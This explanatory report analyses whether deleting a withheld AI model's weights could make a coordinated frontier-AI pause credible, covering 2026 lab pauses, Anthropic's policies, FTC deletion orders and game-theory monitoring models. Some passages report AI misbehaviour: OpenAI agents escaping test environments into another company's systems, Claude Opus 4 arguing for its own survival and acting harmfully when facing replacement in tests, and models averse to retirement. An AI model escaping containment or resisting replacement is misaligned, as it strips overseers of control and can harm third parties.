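# Deleting a withheld AI model's weights as a credible commitment in a coordinated pause

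## What would it mean to delete a withheld model during a pause?

Deleting a withheld model is a proposed way for an artificial intelligence (AI) developer to make its promise to pause harder to break. In a coordinated pause, rival developers or states agree to stop advancing the most capable AI systems, known as frontier systems, for a time. A developer may enter the pause with a finished model stronger than anything it has released. This report calls the model "withheld" if the developer also agrees not to use it during the pause. A developer that keeps such a model can abandon the pause and pull ahead within days. Deleting the model means the developer would first have to build it again, which gives rivals who can see this more reason to trust the developer and to pause themselves.

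### Weights, training and running a model

The models at issue are neural networks, which use long chains of simple arithmetic to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A network's weights are the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. A frontier model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and training sets their values. Developers run text through the network, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjust every weight slightly so that the prediction would have been better. Doing this over trillions of words is called pretraining. Developers then train the model further, using methods such as reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that led to success on tasks such as writing working code.

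Training is slow partly because each adjustment to the weights starts from the result of the previous one, so extra chips speed up the work only to a point. A frontier run can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, following months of experiments and data preparation.

Running a finished model needs none of this. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can load the weights into the chips' memory and run the model the same day. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up only two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive and cross a 10-gigabit network link in under half an hour.

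A withheld model is a tool for AI development as well as a product to sell. By June 2026 Claude, the model family of the US developer Anthropic, was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A stronger withheld model is therefore a stronger tool for building the next one. That makes it the natural starting point for a breakout, in which a party to the pause secretly or openly resumes capability development to gain a decisive lead.

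Deleting a model means deleting more than one file. Training software saves snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during a run, and staff make compressed or specially tuned versions afterwards. A developer could use many of these to recover most of the model far faster than by starting from scratch, so a deletion that left them intact would mean little. After the deletion, the developer would still have the training data, the code, the chips and whatever its staff have learned, and could use them to make another model of the same ability. The time this would take is the retraining time.

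### Four kinds of restraint

People use "pause" to mean several different acts, and a developer can do any one of them without the others. The times in this table are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Restraint | What the developer gives up | What it still has | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not releasing the model | Sales and public use | Full use inside the company | Days |
| Not using it internally | Its help with research and coding | The weights, ready to load | Hours to days |
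| Not training a successor | Progress beyond its present models | Every existing model, withheld ones included | Training can restart at once; a new model takes months |
| Destroying the model | The finished model | Data, code, chips and know-how | The retraining time |

Most people take an AI pause to mean a ban on training, which does nothing about a model that already exists. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023), an early design for a coordinated pause, shows how this gap arises. Under their proposal, developers would test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would halt its training and deployment, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. Other developers, once notified, would do the same.

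Under this scheme, the developer keeps the failed model. It contains the model, for instance by cutting it off from outside networks, and guards it against theft, in future perhaps to a military standard. Researchers then study why the model failed and try to make it safer, which they could not do if it had been deleted. Security against theft does not stop the developer itself from breaking the pause. For that, Alaga and Schuett look to public pressure, whistleblowers, contracts, auditors and regulators. They concede that a developer bound only by contract could resume work and pay the fine, and such a developer would still have the model.

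### The record of 2026

Partly withheld models and partial pauses already exist. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed on 7 April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The company released the model, as Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. Anthropic limited the release but kept the model in use, so the model was not withheld in the full sense defined above.

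Two months later, Anthropic made a broader proposal. In a 4 June post, co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development (Quartz, 2026). The offer was conditional on several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, stopping under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic argued that a company stopping alone would change who was in front and accomplish much less (Michael West Media, *Anthropic urges AI pause, sees risk of losing control*).

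Anthropic also said that a pause would need a credible way for developers to show that they had slowed, and it cited treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Deleting a withheld model could provide part of that evidence. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's June post was a genuine call to slow down. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai read it as part of a safety narrative that strengthens Anthropic's market position. If outsiders are this skeptical of a proposal to pause, they are unlikely to trust a developer's promise to keep to one without evidence.

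OpenAI was the next to stop some of its work. In July its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August the company said it had paused parts of its training for two weeks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs remained on hold after that, while smaller runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited, as a further reason for caution, preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's risk policy. OpenAI thus had a powerful unreleased model, possibly unfinished, while it was holding back training, which is close to the situation in which deletion would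 become a question.

*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company stopped again in September, after an agent found another way out of its test environment. This pause went further, covering training, evaluation and any running of the newest models with access to tools, though ChatGPT and the paid service for outside developers continued, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (Qianlong, 2026). OpenAI also said that it would begin a new training run instead of restarting the one in which the escape had happened. Abandoning a run is the nearest thing to deletion in the year's record, but it differs because the run's checkpoints remain usable until somebody erases them. OpenAI's announcement concerned the run, not its checkpoints. By 23 October, OpenAI was describing the stronger containment with which it would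 resume frontier training, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He also wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited the internal use of one model while testing continued (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company would also try waiting 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it for research on improving later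 ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

None of these measures involved deleting a model. They were not a coordinated pause either, since each company acted alone and could reverse its decision at any time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing it down. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), also explains that "pacing" does not mean halting training. Still, there is wide support for some international brake on AI development. Axios reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging Washington to back a framework for one.

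After the November announcement, a commenter called Archimedes raised a question under StanislavKrym's post that applies to any pause on training. Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining its next models and be about to spend the six weeks on later stages of training, so that the "pause" was a normal point in the cycle. Another commenter answered that staff would expose such a blatant deception. They might, but outsiders still had no way to check, and a rival government would be unlikely to rely for its security on an unknown employee speaking up.

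### The proposal and its standing

Deletion is meant to address the part of this worry that concerns finished models. The parties to a pause would agree on a level of capability at which to freeze. A developer with a withheld model above that level would destroy it, under whatever inspection the parties could arrange, and would then need at least its retraining time to regain its old position. This would lengthen the other parties' response window, the time they have to detect a breakout and respond before the lead becomes decisive. If this worked, the promise to pause would become a credible commitment, one that others can believe because the developer can no longer break it or would lose too much by breaking it. There are two main objections. A rival may cheat after the developer has destroyed the model it most needed to catch up or defend itself. The rival may also never be able to confirm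 the deletion, because a covert copy, kept secretly after the developer has declared the model gone, could fit on a single drive.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full case for the proposal. The closest suggestion, from online discussions of how to enforce a pause, is to destroy the weights of the strongest existing models, including ones already on sale, so that anyone who cheats has to start from a weaker model. The aim there is to slow every party down, not to show that one developer can be believed, although the same act might do both. Anthropic, by contrast, has promised to preserve the weights of models it has released.

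### A running example

In a simple example, two developers, leader A and follower B, agree to freeze at the level of the best models that both now have in use. A also has a withheld model that is six months beyond that level, measured at the pre-pause pace of development. B has nothing above the frozen level, so it is six months behind A's best model. If A deleted that model, it would need only three months to retrain one as good, rather than six, because it would already know which methods had worked.

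If A kept the withheld model, it could break the pause and be using its six-month advantage within a week. If A deleted the model, the two sides would start level. A would then need three months of cheating to regain its old position, while B would need six to reach the same point, working at the old pace and without A's methods.

The figures are illustrative, though the six-month gap has some basis in industry estimates. In a passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-month gap would therefore be wide between two American companies and at the low end of that range between an American and a Chinese one. The three months of retraining time is an assumption. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a race, and by that standard three months is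 a long time for a company to go without its best model.

Three of the example's simplifications matter more than the rest. The example has one rival, where a real pause would have several. It also holds the pace of progress constant, whereas Amodei reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. Finally, it assumes that B knows about the withheld model and roughly how strong it is. If A had kept the model secret, B would first learn of it when A announced its deletion, and would have only A's word that it had existed.

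## Have developers ever promised, or been ordered, to delete a model?

Anthropic once promised to delete a model's weights if it could not secure them, and US regulators have ordered several companies to destroy models. Anthropic wanted to keep the weights from thieves, and the regulators wanted to stop companies from profiting from data they should not have had. Neither was trying to reassure a rival, but these precedents still show how a deletion promise can be worded and who would confirm that a company had kept it. They also show that another promise, or a court, may prevent a deletion.

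### Anthropic's deletion clause

The promise was part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025. The policy required stronger safeguards for models with certain dangerous capabilities. For example, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or nuclear weapons, Anthropic had to meet its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard. The standard was meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most other attackers from stealing the weights. It did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic.

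If a model turned out to need this standard before Anthropic had put it in place, the company would try interim measures, such as moving the weights to an isolated network used for nothing else. Anthropic promised that if no interim measure was good enough, "we will delete model weights." It called this situation unlikely and expected to need such restrictions only rarely. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 standard later that month, when it released Claude Opus 4, and appears never to have announced a deletion under the clause.

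The clause lacked the outside checks that a signal to rivals would need. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether interim measures were enough, and no outsider had a role in observing or confirming a deletion. Deleting weights prevents their theft whether or not anyone believes they are gone, but it reassures a rival only if the rival believes it happened.

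Under the clause, Anthropic would also not train any model as capable as the one at issue until the security standard was in place. It would monitor models during pretraining and stop if one reached that level. Deletion alone would have set the company back by the time it took to retrain the model, but the ban on training meant that it could not start rebuilding. A pause that relied on deletion would also need such a ban.

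The clause lasted until 24 February 2026 and is absent from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). That version also withdrew the company's promises to hold back regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic considered fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models, and now asks instead what argument a developer should be able to make that its systems are safe. The changelog describes the new version only as a comprehensive rewrite and does not mention deletion.

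Later versions have not restored the clause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) made clearer that the company might still choose to pause development, but added nothing about destroying weights. Version 3.2 dealt with outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, more say over those reviews, according to Anthropic's version history (2026). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still has no deletion clause.

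Anthropic's rewritten policy recommends that developers of the most capable models guard their weights against the strongest attackers not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. It adds that developers inside such a regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. A coordinated pause could be such a regime. If so, it would weaken Anthropic's old reason for deletion, since fewer capable actors would be trying to steal the model. Any remaining reason to delete it would come mostly from the need to reassure the other parties.

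### The promise to preserve weights

On 4 November 2025, while the deletion clause was still in force, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers every model that Anthropic deploys "for significant internal use" from then on, and it has no exception for a model that is too dangerous to keep. For nearly four months, Anthropic therefore had one policy that could have required it to delete a model that another policy required it to keep.

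Anthropic gave four reasons for preserving weights:

- Some users value particular models, even when newer ones are more capable.
- Researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
- Some models have acted against their developer's wishes in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival, and it turned to harmful behaviour when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic hopes that models will find retirement less threatening if it keeps their weights.
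- Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, a concern known as model welfare. Anthropic calls this reason the most speculative.

Anthropic has begun to act on the promise. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full new retirement process. Paying users can still talk to it, and outside developers can request access, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

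People who reject the welfare argument may still want to keep weights. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the software developer Simon Willison, who dismissed two of the four reasons as "bizarre science fiction" but fully supported archiving weights. The research argument for keeping weights is much less controversial, and it also applies to a withheld model.

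### The objection that some models must go

In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Häggström grants that Anthropic has a considerable case for promising to keep its models' weights, but he thinks it should not have done so. He imagines Anthropic discovering that a model it has sold for some time is extremely dangerous, perhaps because it can help to build biological weapons or improve itself. Keeping the weights might then be reckless, because an outsider could steal them or the model could smuggle them out. Häggström also rejects the argument based on shutdown avoidance. He argues that if a company needs a policy to keep an AI from turning on it, it should not have built and released that AI.

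A reader replied that Anthropic could store such a model in a secure offline facility, let researchers study what had gone wrong, and set a date for permanent deletion. Häggström accepts that sealed storage might sometimes be the right choice, but he thinks the company should weigh the risks when the case arises, without an earlier promise influencing the decision.

*Model weight preservation* considers the argument that an unconditional promise to preserve weights might help a developer strike deals with AI systems that don't share its goals, since the developer would have something firm to offer them. The essay responds that nobody would believe such a promise, because a company facing a catastrophe would break it. A promise with stated safety exceptions would be easier to believe. That seems right, so a developer that might one day delete a model as part of a pause should write that exception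 into its preservation policy now.

The same essay doubts that storing a model's weights does much for its welfare. It compares weights to DNA: if scientists stored a person's DNA and later used it to create new people, the original person would not have survived. Weights hold far more of a model's psychology than DNA holds of a person's, but the essay argues that even a person's exact psychological double in a distant galaxy would not count as that person's survival. The being whose interests matter, if there is one, might be a model running on particular hardware or a single conversation, and storing a copy of the weights would save neither. On this view, deleting a withheld model would do little harm beyond any done whenever a developer shuts a model down.

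Both the essay and Mowshowitz express more concern about the precedent. Later models will learn from their training data how developers treated earlier ones, and Mowshowitz expects this to affect their behavior. A deletion meant to reassure rivals would have to be public, so later models would almost certainly learn of it.

Some evidence suggests that models object to being retired, but it is hard to interpret. Starlight (2026), writing for the research group Anima Labs in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, says that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to their own retirement. Newer ones are much less averse, which Starlight suspects may be an unhealthy adaptation to how their developer treats them. Models' answers about retirement depend heavily on who asks and how, as Anthropic acknowledges about its own interviews. These answers also concern retirement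 rather than deletion, and retirement usually leaves the weights intact.

These arguments give a developer reason to hesitate before deleting a model, and perhaps to explain its decision in terms that later models could accept. They are weaker for a withheld model than for a released one, because a withheld model has had few conversations and few people have come to rely on it. If deleting the model would keep a pause from collapsing, a speculative harm to that one model would be a poor reason to refuse.

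### Does the promise cover a withheld model?

A withheld model is unreleased, so Anthropic's promise would cover it only if the company had deployed it for "significant internal use", a phrase Anthropic did not define. The promise would clearly cover a model that Anthropic had used for months to write its code, even if the company stopped using it when the pause began. It probably would not cover a model that had only gone through safety tests.

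The most useful models are therefore the most likely to come under the promise, because a developer has good reason to use a strong new model immediately. Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research could leave a short gap before the promise applies. If a pause began in those two weeks, Anthropic could arguably delete the model without breaking the promise. After that, each week of use would make this harder to argue.

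Claude Mythos Preview is a more awkward case, because it's debatable whether its limited release was public. A pause agreement would do better to name the models it covers than to rely on phrases like these.

The promise is voluntary, so Anthropic could change it. But if it broke a public promise in order to make a second one more convincing, rivals would have reason to doubt the second. Anthropic could avoid most of this problem by openly amending the policy before a pause to allow deletions that an agreement requires.

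### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have publicly promised to delete or preserve a model. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for halting further development if a model reaches the "Critical" level before the company has worked out adequate safeguards. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for stronger protection against theft as models become more dangerous. Under both frameworks, the developer keeps the existing model. When Anthropic promised to preserve its models, Mowshowitz wrote that the promise went beyond anything he had seen from other laboratories.

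A company's announcement that it is retiring a model reveals little about whether it will delete the weights, because retirement usually means only that customers can no longer use the model. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but that its service for outside developers would not change for the time being. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a long-standing customer asked whether the company stores the weights of such models or permanently deletes them. That the customer had to ask suggests that a rival government could learn little from public statements.

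OpenAI has since had a model much closer to the withheld kind. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of its newest model, Astra 6.1, after internal tests showed that the model did not meet the company's safety standards, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). Cancelling a release does not determine whether staff may use the model or what happens to its weights. Without a preservation promise like Anthropic's to break, OpenAI could delete such a model, but it could also keep and use it.

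### US orders to destroy models

The clearest examples of compulsory deletion come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The agency has required companies to destroy models built with improperly obtained data, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The reasoning is that a company that deletes only the data keeps much of what it gained, because the model has already learned from it. The FTC used the remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data about Facebook users, and in three later settlements with more ordinary businesses.

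| Company and year of settlement | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Its photo app misled users about facial recognition, and it kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts | Those photos, facial data from users who had not consented, and models developed with users' facial data |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo, 2022 | Their weight-loss app collected data from children as young as eight without proper parental consent | The children's data and any algorithms derived from it |
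| Rite Aid, 2023 | Its pharmacies used facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | The images it had collected and any models or algorithms derived from them |

The companies themselves certified that they had complied. Everalbum, for example, had 90 days to destroy the models and then had to confirm to the FTC in writing, under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. Suppliers may hold copies as well as the developer, and Rite Aid also had to instruct outside companies to delete what they held. The FTC can demand further reports and seek civil penalties from a company that breaks an order, but these settlements did not require a technical test showing that every copy was gone.

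A sworn statement is somewhat credible when the person signing it can go to prison for lying and colleagues can report the lie. Two American developers might accept such statements from each other as part of a pause. A Chinese developer or the Chinese government would have much less reason to trust an American developer's statement, because US authorities would be the ones punishing a lie, and they might prefer the model to survive. They would also need some way to check the deletion itself.

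Everalbum's case also shows that a developer may lose little by deleting a model it has already replaced. By the time of the settlement, the company had closed its photo app and renamed itself Paravision, and it said it had already launched a newer facial recognition model that did not use the disputed data. Rivals in a pause would need to know whether a developer offering to delete a model had a substitute ready.

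The FTC does not appear to have ordered the destruction of a frontier language model. Everalbum could identify the models it had trained on its users' faces, whereas a frontier developer trains on trillions of words from a vast number of sources. Removing one disputed source might mean retraining the whole model, so the same order would cost far more. US courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies under copyright law. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it asked for the destruction of models that incorporated its articles.

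### When the law forbids deletion

In May 2025 a judge in the *Times* lawsuit ordered OpenAI to keep records of ChatGPT's answers that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to erase. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments to those users. The duty to keep new records ended that September. A court order could likewise prevent a developer from deleting a model's weights as it had promised its rivals.

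In the United States, anyone who is involved in a lawsuit, or can reasonably foresee one, must keep relevant evidence even without a special order. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when electronic evidence is lost because a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and it can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can take measures to repair that harm. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable to that party, or even decide the case against it. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

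Whether this would protect a withheld model's weights depends on the dispute. In a copyright case, records of the training data might be enough to show what the developer copied, although the plaintiffs might also want to test whether the model could reproduce their work. The weights would matter more after a safety incident. If an AI agent broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, the victim's experts might want to run the same model to see how it behaved. A retrained model would be a poor replacement, because equally capable models can behave differently.

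A developer that deleted its model to support a pause could argue that it never meant to hide evidence, though the opposing party would point out that the deletion was convenient. The argument might spare the developer the heaviest penalties, but a judge could still order measures to remedy the harm that the lost evidence did to the opposing party. The risk is greatest for models that have already caused harm, which are the most likely to be involved in lawsuits and also the ones that supporters of a pause would most want deleted.

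The FTC has faced the same conflict. Its order against Everalbum let the company keep material it had to preserve as evidence in pending litigation. Everalbum had to tell the agency what it was keeping and why, then delete the material once the duty ended. A pause agreement could copy this arrangement, but the parties would have to accept that a lawful copy of the model still existed, possibly for years. To avoid that, the developer would need permission to delete the model from the court or its opponents in the litigation, or a new law that put the pause agreement ahead of the duty to preserve evidence.

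## Why is a promise to pause hard to believe?

A court can punish a company that breaks an FTC order, but none could punish the United States or China for breaking a pause. Two rival companies could at best sue each other over a contract after the damage was done. Each party to a pause therefore has to judge whether the others will still want to keep their promise once everyone has stopped. They might not, because a party may prefer a pause to a race and still gain most by advancing while its rivals stay paused. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem.

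The political scientist James Fearon gave the best-known account of this problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because war is costly, there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one partly because neither side can trust the other to keep to it. He compares them to two gunslingers who would each most like to kill the other by stealth, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Both would gain from a deal to leave each other alone, but they may not be able to make one without a sheriff to enforce it.

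Another of Fearon's explanations is private information. Each side knows its own strength better than its rival does, and often has a reason to misstate it. A withheld model creates both problems.

### Four outcomes of a pause agreement

The economist Li Gan applies the same reasoning to AI. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes a game between two countries, a leader and a follower, which each choose whether to pause or advance. Surviving is worth 1 to each country, and full strategic control, roughly the power that would come with the most advanced AI, is worth another 4. A catastrophe would destroy both. Advancing raises the chance of a catastrophe and also costs more than pausing. In the main example, the payoffs are the same for both countries:

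| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Its share of control | Its costs | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual pause | 10% | Half | 0.2 | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Unanswered breakout: it advances while its rival pauses | 20% | All | 0.8 | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Race: both advance | 40% | Half | 0.8 | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| Waiting: it pauses while its rival advances | 20% | None | 0.2 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

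A country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries advance without monitoring and get 1.0 each, although they would each get 2.5 if both paused.

The result can occur even if neither government is reckless. Both would much prefer a pause to a race, and both know it. But a government that says so doesn't make its promise more believable, because a government planning a breakout would say the same.

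### How much monitoring would a pause need?

Monitoring can make cheating less attractive if the other side learns of a breakout early enough to respond. The time it has to do so is the response window. When the follower breaks out, Gan takes this window to be the time the follower needs to catch up with the halted leader, minus the time the leader needs to restart its programme. The follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up, because at first it progresses mostly by absorbing what the leader has already discovered, and this slows as the gap closes. If the leader can restart immediately, the window at the start of the pause is therefore 12 months. For a breakout by the leader, Gan simply assumes a 12-month window.

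Suppose that inspectors discover a breakout at random, at an average rate of *m* findings a month. The chance that they discover nothing during a window of *w* months is e^(−*mw*), where e is about 2.718. If they find the breakout in time, the other side restarts and the cheat gets the race payoff, 1.0. Otherwise the cheat gets 3.2. On average, then, cheating is worth

1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−*mw*)

while keeping the pause is worth 2.5. Cheating stops paying once e^(−*mw*) falls to 1.5/2.2, which happens when *mw* reaches 0.383. So monitoring deters a breakout if

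*m* ≥ 0.383 / *w*.

With a 12-month window, this comes to about 0.032 findings a month, so inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a breakout. Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

The countries must also be willing to pay for the monitoring. In the example, it costs each country 27 × *m*. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more to each of them than a race, so neither will pay more than 1.5, and *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the countries have less time than this to respond, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than they gain by pausing instead of racing.

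These numbers are illustrative. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the monitoring cost is also a chosen input. Halving that cost would shorten the critical window to 3.45 months, while doubling it would lengthen the window to 13.79 months. That is longer than the 12 months available, so the countries could not agree to a pause. The response window also shrinks during a pause, because both countries keep adding chips.

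The cost of monitoring in Gan's game includes only the resources spent on it. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can endanger a country's security. AI developers would have a similar worry, since an inspector who can confirm what a company is training may also learn how. If this makes inspection more costly than Gan assumes, the parties would need a longer window.

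### Why deterrence may not be enough

A rival might reject a pause that meets both of these conditions. At the minimum level of monitoring, inspectors catch only 32% of breakouts in time. That is enough to make cheating a bad bet on average, but a government that cheated would still have a 68% chance of success. Gan doesn't calculate the chance of success at the highest level of monitoring the countries would accept, but the same formula gives 51% for a 12-month window. A rival that saw a successful breakout as a threat to its existence would probably want better odds. Reducing the chance of success to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country in the example would accept.

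The side that discovers a breakout must also want to respond to it. In the example it does, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But if a race is dangerous enough, the injured side may prefer to let the cheat win. Gan repeats the calculation with the much higher risks from a separate simulation of AI development, in which a race that starts immediately ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At first the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. The threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. This is a problem for supporters of a pause, because rivals have less reason to fear that a government will start a race if it believes racing is very dangerous.

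Monitoring makes a pause possible, but the countries may still race even when all the game's conditions hold. If each country expects the other to cheat, each does better by cheating too, whatever the inspectors find.

Repeated dealings could make a promise to pause more believable. Gan notes that countries expecting to renew an agreement have future cooperation to lose, which the game leaves out because it covers a single round of decisions. But the prospect of renewal would do least to prevent the most important kind of breakout, one that gives a country a decisive lead, because that country would no longer need its rival's cooperation.

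### What a withheld model changes

In Gan's game, no country has a withheld model. Each country's best model stays at the level it had reached when the pause began, and a country that breaks out has to start its research from there. A developer with a withheld model did some of that research before the pause.

The closest case in the paper is a pause between two equally capable countries. If any lead is enough to win, a country that secretly advances wins before the other can respond, so no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. Gan therefore also considers leads that are decisive only once they reach a certain length. The countries can support a pause for about the first year if that length is 12 months, but can't support one at all if it is six months.

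The same approach works for the running example, in which A and B freeze at the same level and A has a withheld model six months beyond it. Suppose a 12-month lead would be decisive and AI progresses at a constant pace. A would have to cheat for 12 months to gain that lead without the withheld model, but only six months with it. The table applies Gan's deterrence condition to these cases, which the paper does not consider. The table also includes a case in which a six-month lead is decisive and A needs only a week to start using its model.

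| What A has | Decisive lead | B's response window | Findings needed a month | Would both sides pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No withheld model | 12 months | 12 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| A model six months ahead | 12 months | 6 months | 0.064 | No |
| A model six months ahead | 6 months | About a week | 1.7 | No |

The third column does not depend on Gan's payoffs, because any head start A already has shortens the time B has to respond, whatever winning is worth. With Gan's payoffs, a six-month head start is enough to bring that time below the critical 6.89 months, and a pause that both sides would have accepted is no longer worth the monitoring it would require.

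The constant pace probably understates the strength of A's position, because A would use its withheld model to do the remaining research, and a stronger model should make that research faster. Inspectors would also have more trouble spotting the start of such a breakout, because running a withheld model could look much like running a permitted one, whereas a frontier training run would be harder to disguise. The same inspection budget might therefore produce fewer findings just when B needs more of them.

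B can work out that A could cheat quickly and would gain from it. That may be enough for B to refuse to pause, even if it doesn't think A is planning to cheat. A would then lose the benefits of a pause because of a model it may never have intended to use.

B may not even know whether A has a withheld model. A developer entering a pause has a reason to hide its best model or understate what the model can do, and a developer with no withheld model will find that hard to prove. After a year in which Anthropic limited access to Mythos and OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra 6.1, a cautious rival would probably suspect every leading developer of holding something back. A could promise to leave its withheld model alone, but this would be no more believable than the promise to pause, because a developer that meant to break it could make it just as easily.

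### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

A company can drop a promise to pause if nobody else can enforce it. From September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026, in the same rewrite that removed the deletion clause.

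Anthropic gave three reasons:

- The company often could not tell whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Longer studies also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
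- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.
- The company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

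Anthropic's public explanations repeatedly cited competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*). In an interview for Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, he said that Anthropic had hoped its policy would lead to legislation or a treaty, which had not happened. He also argued that a company that stopped training while others went ahead would lose credibility when talking about risks.

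Shakeel Hashim, who conducted that interview, accepted that the argument made sense on its own terms but thought it more accurate to say that Anthropic "will not", rather than "cannot", commit to certain practices alone. On this view, the developer that seemed most committed to safety had admitted that even it could not be trusted to keep a voluntary promise. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told TIME that Anthropic believed it had to move its safety plans into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risks were not keeping up with capabilities, as Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reports.

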